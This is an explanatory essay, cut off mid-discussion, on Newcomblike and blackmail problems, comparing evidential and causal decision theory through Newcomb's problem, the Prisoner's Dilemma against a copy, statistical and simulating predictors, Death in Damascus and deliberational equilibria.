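# Newcomblike and Blackmail Problems: Where Classical Decision Theory and Game Theory Fail

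## What do standard decision theory and game theory tell an agent to do?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what the world is like. Game theory deals with the special case in which the uncertain part of the world consists of other agents' choices. Both work well for most decisions, but they have trouble with a small family of cases in which another party predicts what the agent will do and acts on the prediction. The agent's choice is then correlated with its circumstances, even though the choice comes too late to affect them. Philosophers call a decision Newcomblike when its outcome is correlated with the agent's choice in some way other than through the choice's effects. The name comes from a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960. In one group of these cases, the blackmail problems, someone demands payment after predicting whether the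 victim would pay. Whether the classical theories are wrong in these cases, or only lead to bad outcomes, depends on exactly what they recommend, which requires some definitions.

### Expected utility

Take a student who is deciding whether to study for an exam. Her *acts* are studying and not studying. The *states* are the ways the world might turn out, so far as they matter to her: she passes, or she fails. An act and a state together fix an outcome, such as passing after a term without any fun, and a *utility* is a number for how much she values that outcome. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives her these utilities:

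| | She passes | She fails |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 |

An act *dominates* another if it does better in every state. Choosing the dominant act is a safe rule only when the states are independent of the acts. In the table, not studying dominates studying, because it gives the student 5 rather than 1 if she passes and −2 rather than −8 if she fails. Not studying is still a mistake, because studying makes her more likely to pass. Much of what follows depends on what "independent" means.

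The remedy is to weight the utility of each outcome by how likely that outcome is given the act. The sum of these weighted utilities is the act's *expected utility*. Suppose the student is 90 per cent confident of passing if she studies and 20 per cent confident if she doesn't. The expected utility of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study. The probabilities are her own degrees of confidence, and the utilities reflect her own preferences.

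### Seeing and doing

"Likely given the act" has two readings, and the two standard theories part over them. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses ordinary conditional probability: how probable is the state, on the evidence that the agent performs the act? Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper that goes on to propose a rival to both theories, write the rule in essentially this form, where *u(a, s)* is the utility of doing *a* in state *s* and the sum runs over all the states:

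EDT: choose the act *a* with the highest Σ P(*s* | *a*) × *u(a, s)*

Causal decision theory (CDT) asks how probable the state would be if the agent were to bring the act about:

CDT: choose the act *a* with the highest Σ P(*s* | do(*a*)) × *u(a, s)*

The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2013), in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, a paper he first presented in 1994. In his example, someone who sees that a barometer reads low learns something about the chance of a storm, but someone who squeezes the barometer until it reads low does not. Ordinary conditioning on "the reading is low" would treat the two cases alike, because probability theory by itself has no separate operation for interfering with the world.

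Pearl's repair needs a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to their direct effects. A graph for the barometer has three nodes:

Barometer reading ← Air pressure → Storm

Each variable has a mechanism that sets its value from its direct causes and some chance. To find the effect of do(reading = low), one deletes every arrow into the reading, fixes the reading at low and leaves the other mechanisms alone. *Causality without potential outcomes and the dynamic approach* (2019) explains that the purpose of this procedure is to find the effect a factor has when nothing else influences that factor, as in a randomised experiment.

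As an invented example, suppose the pressure is low on 30 per cent of days, the barometer tracks it perfectly, and storms follow on 80 per cent of low-pressure days and 10 per cent of the others. Then P(storm | reading low) is 0.8, but P(storm | do(reading low)) is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31, which is how often storms occur without the intervention. The joint probability of the three variables is P(pressure) × P(reading | pressure) × P(storm | pressure), and the intervention removes the middle factor.

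CDT treats an agent's act as if it were set from outside. The act has causes in the agent's character and history, but CDT removes the arrows from those causes to the act in the causal graph, so anything upstream of the act keeps the probability it already had.

Some causal decision theorists formulate the theory without "do". In the 1970s and early 1980s, its founders used either the probabilities of conditionals ("if I were to do *a*, then *s* would obtain") or an average over hypotheses about what depends causally on what. Schwarz's *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* traces the version with "do" to a 1994 suggestion by Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour, and argues that fixing its problems leads more or less back to the older theories. The choice matters little for most purposes because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*,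 the versions recommend the same acts wherever their background assumptions hold.

EDT and CDT agree about the student because whatever led her to study affects her exam result only through the studying. Her causal graph is Diligence → Studying → Passing. Pearl shows that observing an act and intervening to bring it about give the same probability of an outcome when the act's causes carry no further information about the outcome once we know the act. P(pass | study) and P(pass | do(study)) are therefore both 0.9, and both theories arrive at the same expected utilities, 0.1 against −0.6. The act itself causes all of the correlation between act and outcome, as it does in many ordinary decisions. The theories also agree on the problems Leonard Savage analysed in 1954, where the acts don't change the probabilities of the states.

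The same numbers can also fit a different causal graph, in which studying has no effect on anyone's marks and a hidden talent makes people both likely to study and likely to pass. The student can still be 90 per cent confident of passing given that she studies and 20 per cent given that she doesn't. EDT therefore still assigns 0.1 to studying and −0.6 to not studying, and recommends studying. CDT cuts the arrow from talent to studying, which leaves her chance of passing the same whatever she does. It recommends not studying, which is better by 4 if she passes and by 6 if she fails. Causal theorists thus consider the dominance argument sound here, though it was a mistake in the original case, while evidential theorists consider it a mistake in both. Both camps require states to be independent of acts, but one means causal independence and the other probabilistic independence. *Belief, Desire,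 and Rational Choice* observes that each camp accuses the other of the student's original mistake.

### When the state is another player

A game is a decision problem in which the states are other people's choices. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the police question two suspects, you and your partner, in separate rooms, and each of you can confess or stay silent. The numbers below, again from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, are years in prison written as negatives, with yours first and your partner's second.

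| | Partner confesses | Partner stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| You confess | −5, −5 | 0, −8 |
| You stay silent | −8, 0 | −1, −1 |

A *best response* is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected utility given what that player believes the others will do. Confessing is your best response if your partner confesses (−5 beats −8) and also if your partner stays silent (0 beats −1), so it dominates silence. The same is true for your partner. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player gains by changing only their own, so it never includes a dominated strategy. In the only equilibrium here, both suspects confess and serve five years each, though they would have served only one year each if both had stayed silent. The mathematician John Nash proved in *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951) that every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium, provided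 the players may randomise.

To check that confessing is a best response to a partner who confesses, you compare the payoffs within a column, −5 against −8. You don't compare the −5 for mutual confession with the −1 for mutual silence, because Nash's definition requires each strategy to be the best available "if the strategies of the others are held fixed". This is CDT's calculation with the partner's choice as the state. No causal arrow runs from your act to your partner's, so intervening on yours does not change your partner's. *Translucent Players* (2016) states the assumption explicitly: on the usual definition, a player's beliefs about the others do not change when the player considers switching strategy. Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, call such players "opaque" to one another and consider the assumption unrealistic in many situations.

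The assumption is in tension with the usual reasons for expecting equilibrium play. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* argues that, even in a game with a single Nash equilibrium, we seem to need more than the assumption that the players are rational, know the game, and know these things about each other. We also need to assume that each player can replicate the other's deliberation, or at least its conclusion, although long experience with the same opponent might be enough instead. The case for Nash equilibrium therefore already relies on the players predicting each other rather well, but we then evaluate each possible deviation as though a player who reasoned differently would face the same prediction.

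In other games, the players move in turn. Suppose a newcomer is considering opening a café on a street where an established owner runs the only one. In each pair of payoffs, the newcomer's is listed first.

```
Newcomer
 ├─ stays away ─────────────────────────► 0, 4
 └─ opens ──► Owner
               ├─ shares the trade ─────► 2, 2
               └─ starts a price war ───► −1, −1
```

*Backward induction* solves the tree by starting at the last move and working back. If the newcomer opens, the owner gets 2 by sharing and −1 by fighting, so she will share. The newcomer foresees this and opens, since opening then yields 2 and staying away yields 0. But the game has a second Nash equilibrium, in which the owner plans a price war and the newcomer stays away. The newcomer would lose by opening against that plan, and the owner gains nothing by changing it because she never has to carry it out.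 The economist Reinhard Selten thought this equilibrium was unreasonable because it rests on a threat the owner would not carry out. His *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* says he introduced the idea of a perfect equilibrium to exclude plans that prescribe such unreasonable behaviour in parts of the game that play never reaches. A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* is one whose strategies form a Nash equilibrium in the whole game and in every later part of it that could stand as a game by itself. In the café game, the only such equilibrium is the one in which the newcomer opens and the owner shares.

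Backward induction can lead to very strange recommendations. In the Centipede game, a pot starts at £2, and two players take turns either ending the game or letting the pot grow by £2, for up to 100 rounds. Whoever ends the game gets £2 more than the other player. Reasoning back from the last round implies that the first player should stop immediately, taking £2 and leaving the other with nothing, although each could have had close to £100. Almost nobody does this in practice, and playing on isn't necessarily foolish. A second player who gets a turn has just seen the first player depart from backward induction, and may reasonably expect them to do so again.

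### Policies, precommitment and what counts as failure

The café owner would benefit from being the sort of person who fights. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an act to every observation an agent might make. Hers only needs to specify what she does if a newcomer opens. If the newcomer can tell which policy she has, a policy of fighting is worth 4 to her and a policy of sharing is worth 2. Once a newcomer has opened, though, fighting leaves her 3 worse off than sharing.

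One way out is *precommitment*, binding oneself in advance to an act one would not choose when the time came. The owner might sign and publicise a contract that obliges her to undercut any rival. Thomas Schelling made this strategy famous in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). The Nobel Prize's *Conflict and cooperation through the lens of game theory* credits him with showing that a party can strengthen its position by openly worsening its own options. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2005* (2005) notes that Selten later formalised the idea. Precommitment is consistent with the classical theories. EDT and CDT both recommend signing the contract, because signing causes the newcomer to stay away.

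The difficulty comes when the owner has had no chance to sign anything and the newcomer simply forecasts what she would do. The newcomer is then a *predictor*, meaning anyone or anything that forecasts an agent's choice and acts on the forecast. Predictors can be fallible and ordinary, like a lender who sets terms by guessing whether the borrower will repay. In the café game, if the newcomer's forecasts are right with probability *q* whatever the owner's policy, a policy of fighting earns her 5*q* − 1 on average and a policy of sharing earns 4 − 2*q*, so fighting is the better policy when *q* exceeds 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Yet an owner who waits until a rival has opened and then picks the best act available will share every time, and good forecasters will predict this.

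An agent's way of choosing *fails* when it predictably leaves the agent with less, by the agent's own utilities, than another way of choosing would have. Hers fails in this sense, even if sharing is the best act available to her once the rival has opened.

Whether failure of this sort counts against a theory of *rationality* is disputed. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver whom everybody knows to be too mad to swerve will beat a sane one, but that doesn't show that madness is rational. Causal decision theorists similarly argue that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality, so winning more money in it doesn't show that a choice was rational. Sjölander (2026) complains in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* that authors often say one theory performs better without defining performance. Causal theorists can also concede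 a good deal without giving up their theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it may be rational to cultivate a disposition in advance even though the act it later produces is irrational.

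## Why does Newcomb's problem split the two standard theories?

You enter a room with two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can keep the contents of the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or of both boxes ("two-boxing"). Before you came in, a predictor examined you. She put the million in the opaque box if she expected you to take that box alone, and left it empty if she expected you to take both. She has usually been right about other people, and you know all of this. Nothing you do now can change what is in the boxes.

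The philosopher Robert Nozick, who first discussed the problem in print in 1969, found that people split almost evenly over it and that many on each side thought the other side was just being silly.

### The two calculations

Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, about one-boxers and two-boxers alike, which is the figure that Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use. Let each dollar count as one unit of utility. EDT uses the probability that the opaque box is full given each act:

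One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

Two boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

EDT therefore takes one box. CDT uses the same probability for both acts, because neither act affects the contents. Call that probability *q*:

One box: *q* × 1,000,000

Two boxes: *q* × 1,001,000 + (1 − *q*) × 1,000 = *q* × 1,000,000 + 1,000

For a causal reasoner, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing whatever *q* is. If she expects to take both boxes, and expects the predictor to have foreseen it, she will put *q* at about 0.01. She then values two-boxing at $11,000, as EDT does. The theories differ only on the value of one-boxing, which she will not choose. EDT values it at $990,000, and she values it at $10,000.

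The predictor doesn't have to be anywhere near this good for the theories to conflict. If her accuracy is *R*, EDT prefers one box when

*R* × 1,000,000 > (1 − *R*) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

which simplifies to *R* > 0.5005. In general, with a small prize *s* and a large prize *L*, the threshold is ½(1 + *s*/*L*). A predictor only slightly better than a coin toss is enough when the large prize is a thousand times the small one. Nozick thought it crucial that the predictor be almost certain to be right, and presumed that everyone would take both boxes if she were right only 60 per cent of the time. The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, thinks Nozick was wrong about how people would behave, and that many would still take one box. In any case, somebody who one-boxes at 99 per cent on EDT's grounds has the same grounds at 51 per cent.

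The case for two boxes doesn't need any probabilities:

| | Opaque box is full | Opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The opaque box is already either full or empty. If it is full, taking both boxes gets you $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000. If it is empty, taking both gets you $1,000 rather than nothing. Your choice cannot change what is in the box, so you will be $1,000 better off if you take both. Nozick imagined a friend sitting behind the boxes who can see into the opaque one. She isn't allowed to speak, but you know she wants you to take both boxes, because she would want that whatever she saw.

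Evidential theorists accept every figure in the table but reject the inference. As with the student and the exam, they require the box's contents to be probabilistically independent of your choice, and here the box is 99 times as likely to be full if you take one box as if you take two. Causal theorists require only causal independence, which holds because the predictor has already left.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

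One-boxers taunt two-boxers with the question "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" At 99 per cent accuracy, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000. Everyone can work this out before choosing, and a two-boxer has no special reason to think she will be an exception. *Newcomb University*, a philosophical dialogue, traces the objection to a 1981 paper by David Lewis, himself a two-boxer.

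Lewis replied that the predictor rewards irrationality by reserving the million for people she expects to choose badly. A typical two-boxer chooses between $1,000 and nothing and takes the $1,000, while a typical one-boxer chooses between $1,001,000 and $1,000,000 and takes the smaller sum. On this view, the one-boxer is richer because she had better options, and she gave up $1,000 by taking the worse one.

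Yudkowsky and Soares, whose own rival theory recommends one-boxing, object that this reply assumes what it needs to prove: that one-boxing is irrational. They agree that a problem can be rigged in favour of a bad theory. For instance, a predictor could reward only people who always choose the alphabetically first act. But that predictor would reward people for how they decide, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds only to what they will do, so anyone predictably willing to take one box can get the million.

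The taunt also compares different people. One-boxers are richer than two-boxers, but that doesn't tell us what would happen to a two-boxer who changed her theory. Sjölander therefore asks what people would earn on average if a policymaker could make a whole population follow one theory or the other. Let Δ be the amount by which the chance of a two-boxing prediction rises when everyone follows CDT instead of EDT. CDT then gains each person $1,000 and costs them Δ × $1,000,000 on average, so it earns more whenever Δ is below 0.001. (He assumes that people have correct beliefs about the problem, and that the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to recommend one box.)

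If the predictor relies on age, sex and education, teaching people CDT doesn't change her predictions, so Δ is zero and CDT does better by $1,000, although her predictions may no longer be accurate. If she relies on neural activity that depends on how people make decisions, Δ may be close to 1, in which case EDT does better by nearly $1 million. The taunt is therefore much stronger against some predictors than others, and we can't tell which kind she is from the usual statement of the problem, which gives only her accuracy.

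Professional philosophers lean towards two boxes. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, according to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 39 per cent of the 1,071 who answered the question accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31 per cent one box, and 31 per cent gave some other answer. Another 714 skipped the question or didn't know the problem well enough. Specialists are much less divided. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that 73 per cent of 48 decision theorists favoured two boxes and 21 per cent one. Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein collected all the polls they could find in *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem*, and most of those taken outside philosophy were closer to even, with a lean towards one box. The polls don't show whether specialists favour two boxes because they understand the problem better or because CDT attracts the kind of person who goes into decision theory.

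### Playing against a copy

The same conflict arises in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with no boxes and nobody making predictions. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, consider two identical deterministic agents, each of whom knows that the other is identical. They choose separately, without communicating, and each cares only about its own payoff. Yours comes first in each pair:

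| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| You defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Your choice doesn't affect your copy's, so CDT uses a fixed probability *p* that the copy cooperates. Cooperating is then worth 2*p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = 2*p*, and defecting is worth 3*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1. CDT therefore recommends defecting for every value of *p*. Game theory also recommends defecting, since mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Both copies reason this way and get 1 each. EDT recommends cooperating, because you can expect 2 if you cooperate and 1 if you defect.

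Two of the four cells in the table cannot occur, because identical deterministic agents in identical situations do the same thing. CDT's calculation uses those cells anyway. An agent who is certain her copy will defect (*p* = 0) values cooperating at 0, the payoff for cooperating alone. But if she did cooperate, so would her copy, and she would get 2. Many causal theorists accept all this and still recommend defecting, because it yields 1 more whatever the copy does. They take both boxes in Newcomb's problem for the same reason.

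Soares and Fallenstein concede that CDT is right about a closely related case. If you could reprogram one of the agents after the copying but before the choice, you should make it defect, since the other would be unaffected. If you were writing the program before the copying, you should make it cooperate. The dispute is over what the agent itself should do when it must choose after the copying and cannot make itself different from its copy.

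Lewis argued in 1979 that the Prisoner's Dilemma is a Newcomb problem. Each payoff in the table can be split into two parts. You get 2 if your copy cooperates, and a further 1 if you defect. The 2 corresponds to the million, which depends on something outside your control, and the 1 corresponds to the thousand, which you can take whatever the other prisoner does. In Newcomb's problem, the million depends on a prediction, but Lewis thought that nobody has to make one. A predictor might work by building a replica of you and watching what it does. The other prisoner is already such a replica, if only a rough one, and it doesn't matter whether anyone consults it or whether it chooses before you do. Its choice only has to be evidence about yours, with neither causing the other.

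The equivalence also lets us calculate how similar the two players must be for EDT to cooperate. The small prize is half the large one here, so the threshold is ½(1 + ½), or 75 per cent. If the other player does the same as you 90 per cent of the time and the opposite otherwise, EDT values cooperating at 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and defecting at 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2, so it cooperates, which Soares and Fallenstein consider prudent. At 70 per cent the values are 1.4 and 1.6, and EDT defects, as CDT does. With prizes of a million and a thousand, the threshold would drop back to 50.05 per cent, and two prisoners with only a little in common might pass it.

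José Luis Bermúdez, a philosopher who doubts that any real situation is a Newcomb problem, rejects the equivalence between Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma because players in a Prisoner's Dilemma by definition know nothing about each other's choices. Neal considers this a quarrel over words, since it doesn't help the prisoners decide what to do. His own reservation is that your fellow prisoner's choice would be just as good a guide to any other criminal of your type, so it isn't a prediction of you in particular.

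### Could anyone face such a choice?

Soares and Fallenstein argue that Newcomblike problems are common, even though people don't meet exact copies of themselves and nobody predicts human choices with 99 per cent accuracy. In their view, such problems can arise wherever others know something about how an agent makes decisions and act on what they expect it to do. Their example is an artificial agent whose programmers can predict with 90 per cent accuracy whether it will cooperate with them. On this view, ordinary social life has many weaker cases, since employers, lenders and business partners all judge people before dealing with them.

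Many of these everyday cases don't divide the theories, however. If a lender goes by your credit record, repaying this loan gets you better terms on the next one, and CDT already counts that as an effect of repaying. If an interviewer goes by your nervousness, you can feel it too, so what you do later in the interview may give you no further evidence about the impression you made. EDT and CDT conflict only if the prediction is correlated with your choice even after you take into account everything else you know about yourself.

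Some philosophers doubt that Newcomb's problem ever arises. J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that no conceivable situation could satisfy everything we naturally take the problem to involve. In 2018, Bermúdez challenged defenders of the problem to describe a case fully and to explain how a rational person in it could arrive at the required conditional probabilities. Neal's August 2026 paper tries to meet this challenge with a predictor who uses only ordinary statistics.

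Neal's predictor sorts people into categories by traits such as education, birthplace and brain volume. To learn how each category behaves, she recruits a sample from it, convinces them that they face a real Newcomb problem with a predictor of a certain accuracy, and records what they do. The claimed accuracy is a lie at this stage. If she can't predict that well from her data, she lowers the figure and tries again with new people, until she finds an accuracy she can achieve when people believe the claim.

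She could then predict that everyone will do what most people in their category do, but she would usually predict one-boxers and two-boxers with different accuracy. In one of Neal's examples, 80 per cent of people belong to a category in which 5 per cent take one box, and the other 20 per cent belong to a category in which 55 per cent do. With this method, she would correctly predict 73 per cent of one-boxers and 89 per cent of two-boxers. To even this out, she predicts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a randomly chosen 13.9 per cent of people in the larger one. She then correctly predicts about 77 per cent of both one-boxers and two-boxers. At that accuracy, the expected value under EDT is 770,000 for taking one box and 231,000 for taking two.

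The harder part is keeping participants from working out the prediction themselves. A philosophy student who knows that the predictor asked her only what she studies, and that nearly all philosophy students take both boxes, can infer that the opaque box is empty before she decides. She is practically in the version of the problem where both boxes are transparent, and her choice tells her nothing new. If the categories instead depend on gene variants or brain volume, participants may not know which category they are in. Neal shows that their choice is then evidence about the prediction to exactly the degree that the predictor's accuracy suggests, provided they know nothing else relevant.

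Real people know much else about themselves, and Neal considers this the biggest threat to his scenario. Someone who thinks of an unusual argument for taking two boxes may conclude that the predictor couldn't have predicted it. Neal shows that private knowledge doesn't necessarily break the link between choice and prediction. Whether it would in practice is an empirical question that nobody is likely to settle, but I don't think his argument requires an answer.

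 His argument requires only a case that is easy to imagine and contains no science fiction.

One experiment suggests that modest prediction is possible. In 1992, the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky falsely told 40 people that a computer program had analysed their earlier choices in a series of games and predicted what they would do in a Newcomb problem. The stakes were about a dollar, and 65 per cent took one box. Afterwards, Shafir and Tversky found a simple rule that would have correctly predicted the choices of 70 per cent of the one-boxers and 71 per cent of the two-boxers. Neal points out that these figures probably overstate the rule's accuracy, since Shafir and Tversky chose it using the same 40 people they tested it on.

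### Neal's case for two boxes

Neal thinks that once we know how the predictor works, we should take both boxes. He approaches this through a simpler case, the *impersonal* Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes a single prediction for everyone. She fills every opaque box if most people in the population would take one box, and leaves every box empty if most would take two. Suppose you know that the share of one-boxers is either 80 or 20 per cent, consider these equally likely, and regard yourself as typical. If you take one box, the probability that yours is a one-boxing population is

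(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

Your choice is therefore as good a sign of what is in the box as it would be with a personal predictor who was 80 per cent accurate. Under EDT, taking one box has an expected value of 800,000 and taking both has an expected value of 201,000.

But the taunt fails here. If anyone's opaque box is full, everyone's is, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers around them. One-boxers are rich only when most people in their population take one box, and their own choice did nothing to bring that about.

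An evidential theorist can reply by comparing two populations of equal size, one with 80 per cent one-boxers and the other with 20 per cent. Across both, one-boxers average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000, even though two-boxers do better within each. You don't know which population you are in, and your choice is evidence about it. The impersonal problem doesn't refute this reasoning, but it shows that one-boxers average more only because more of them are in the first population.

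Neal extends the point to personal predictions with an invented town settled by Norwegians and Italians. The two groups differ in diet, religion, reading and much else, and a predictor with access to library loans or bowling scores is right 80 per cent of the time. You don't know which of these differences links your choice to her prediction. Neal argues that if you knew the whole causal story, you would clearly take both boxes whichever story it was, so you should take both even without knowing it. He thinks people resist this conclusion because there are too many possible connections to picture.

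The philosopher Arif Ahmed had already answered an argument of this kind. He argued that your choice is a sign of what is in the box only until you learn the causal details. Learning them gives you a different decision problem, so the right act may differ too, and anyone who insists that it can't is assuming that EDT is wrong. Ahmed's reply seems logically correct, since Neal's inference is the dominance argument with causal stories as the states. The concrete details still make two-boxing more attractive, because changing your mind in front of the boxes doesn't change your bowling score. In Sjölander's terms, Δ is close to zero.

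### If the predictor has to simulate you

Neal argues that a predictor who was right 99.99 per cent of the time would have to simulate each participant's thoughts in detail. A participant's choice might depend on whether a certain memory comes to mind, or on whether her pencil breaks in the middle of a calculation, and no set of categories could capture this. If a mind depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of, the simulation would be conscious and have the same thoughts as the participant. She could not tell whether she was the person or the simulation.

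This changes CDT's answer. If you are the real participant, taking one box rather than two costs you $1,000. If you are the simulation, your choice *causes* the predictor to fill the real box, which gains the real participant $1,000,000. Neal gives the two possibilities equal probability and supposes that you care about the real participant's winnings either way. The expected gain from taking one box is then

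½ × (−1,000) + ½ × 1,000,000 = 499,500

so CDT takes one box, and agrees with EDT. Neal concludes that CDT is right throughout: it takes both boxes when the predictor uses statistics and one when she uses simulation. The intuition that one should take one box against a nearly infallible predictor would then be no evidence for EDT.

The even odds matter less than they might seem to. Let *s* be your probability of being the simulation, and let *w* be how much you would care about the real participant's money if you were, with 1 for full concern and 0 for none. CDT takes one box when

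*s* × *w* × 1,000,000 > (1 − *s*) × 1,000

The argument requires *s* to exceed only 1 in 1,001 with full concern, and *w* to exceed only 0.001 with even odds. It still holds if both numbers change a lot, but it fails if either is zero.

Neal grants that a simulation that doesn't care about the real participant should choose as though it were real, in which case CDT takes both boxes. He doubts that an agent can coherently be so indifferent, because caring about your own future already means caring about somebody who merely resembles you. But CDT takes an agent's utilities as given, and it's hard to see why an agent couldn't value only the money it will itself spend.

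The probability of being a simulation could also be zero. Neal accepts that if simulations had no experiences, and you knew that you did, you should treat the predictor as you would one who uses categories. Accurate prediction also doesn't always require a simulation, since someone who reads a simple program can often work out what it will do without running it. If such a program were the agent and knew how its predictor worked, it would have no reason to suspect that it was a simulation, and under CDT it would take both boxes however accurate the predictor was. Neal treats artificial participants as a separate problem, so his conclusion applies only to people.

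The simulated case also may not count as Newcomb's problem, because the predictor must fill the boxes before you choose, and a simulation chooses before they are filled. Neal acknowledges this, and says that anyone who insists on the requirement should conclude that a Newcomb problem with a nearly perfect predictor is impossible.

The argument doesn't help with the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy. Even if you don't know which of the two agents you are, defecting adds 1 to your own payoff either way. Each agent cares only about its own payoff, so CDT still defects. If you cared equally about both payoffs, cooperating would give a total of 4 or 3 and defecting a total of 3 or 2, depending on whether the other agent cooperates or defects. Cooperating would then be dominant, but the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

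## What goes wrong when choosing an act is evidence against it?

In Newcomb's problem, a causal reasoner needs no opinion about what is in the opaque box, because taking both boxes leaves her $1,000 better off either way. With other predictors, her best act depends on what the predictor did, and her best evidence about that is what she is inclined to do.

The standard example comes from the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who published it in 1978. Death meets you in Damascus and tells you that he is coming for you tomorrow. He works from an appointment book, and he chose the city in advance by predicting where you would be. You can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and you will live only if you end up in the city he didn't choose. In Soares and Levinstein's version, you value your life at $1,000, fleeing costs $1, and Death's predictions are always right:

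| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 1,000 |
| Flee | 999 | −1 |

Under EDT, you stay. You expect to die in either city, and staying saves you a dollar. CDT instead uses one probability for Death's whereabouts whatever you do, since you can't change his appointment. Because he is never wrong, your probability that he is in Damascus has to match your probability that you will stay there. Suppose both are 90 per cent:

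Stay: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 100

Flee: 0.9 × 999 + 0.1 × (−1) = 899

Fleeing looks far better until you are sure that you will flee. Then you are also sure that Death is in Aleppo, so staying is worth 1,000 and fleeing −1. Philosophers call such decisions *unstable* because settling on either act gives you a reason to prefer the other.

### Deliberating to a balance point

Causal theorists reply that you shouldn't act on the first calculation. You are someone who does what looks best, so the discovery that fleeing looks best makes it more likely that you will flee, and therefore more likely that Death is in Aleppo. This evidence is free, and you should take it into account before you go anywhere. *Deliberational* CDT tells you to revise your probabilities and recalculate until the results no longer change your mind. Brian Skyrms developed the method in 1990, and both Frank Arntzenius, in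 *No Regrets* (2008), and James Joyce, in a 2012 paper, applied it to unstable decisions. The calculation might go like this:

| Your probability of staying | Value of staying | Value of fleeing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 899 |
| 0.7 | 300 | 699 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 499 |
| 0.5005 | 499.5 | 499.5 |

The exact steps don't matter much. Soares and Levinstein require only that you grow more confident of whichever act looks attractive, without becoming certain of it at once. In Skyrms's version, which Khan (2023) sets out in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, the probability of an act changes at a rate proportional to its advantage in expected utility. If *p* is your probability of staying, that advantage is

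1,000(1 − *p*) − (1,000*p* − 1) = 1,001 − 2,000*p*

so *p* rises when it is below 0.5005 and falls when it is above. Wherever you start, you end up with a probability of 0.5005 that you will stay and 0.4995 that you will flee.

You still have to go somewhere, and the three philosophers disagree about what you may do next. Skyrms leaves you undecided because, as Khan explains, the only acts in his model are staying and fleeing, and at the balance point you have settled on neither. Joyce permits you to do either, or to toss a coin with any bias you like, because you have no reason to prefer one act to the other.

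Arntzenius thinks that decision theory evaluates your credences about your acts, not the acts themselves. It requires you to finish deliberating with probabilities of 0.5005 and 0.4995, but it doesn't determine which city you should be in tomorrow. He admits that this is odd, but he thinks it is no better to say that you decide to flee with a certain probability. You would need a chance device to carry out such a decision, and people rarely have one. With one, you would face a different problem, which has a separate act for every setting of the device.

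Soares and Levinstein assume that a causal reasoner will choose each act with the probability she assigns to choosing it, since otherwise her beliefs about herself would be predictably wrong. She then flees to Aleppo slightly less than half the time, and when she does, she pays her dollar and dies there. At the balance point she values each act at $499.50, although she knows she will end up with either nothing or −$1. A causal theorist can say that the figure is correct for what it measures, because wherever she goes, she would have lived had she gone to the other city. Soares and Levinstein find little comfort in that. Deliberation makes her beliefs consistent without improving her chances of survival.

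### Acts you would regret choosing

Arntzenius wants deliberation to settle because he thinks a rational person shouldn't be able to foresee regretting her decision. He names this maxim after Edith Piaf and illustrates it with a case that the philosopher Andy Egan published in 2007. Johnny has a button that kills all psychopaths. He values living in a world without them at 10, dying as one of them at −100, and not pressing at 0. He puts the chance that he is a psychopath at 1 per cent, but because pressing the button is what a psychopath would do, he would raise it to 90 per cent if he learned that he was going to press.

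Pressing the button doesn't turn anyone into a psychopath, so at first CDT values it at 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−100) = 8.9 and recommends it. Once Johnny has decided to press, the value falls to 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−100) = −89. (Arntzenius's paper mistakenly prints −80.) If he decides not to press, he is then sure he isn't a psychopath, and pressing is worth 10, so CDT again recommends it.

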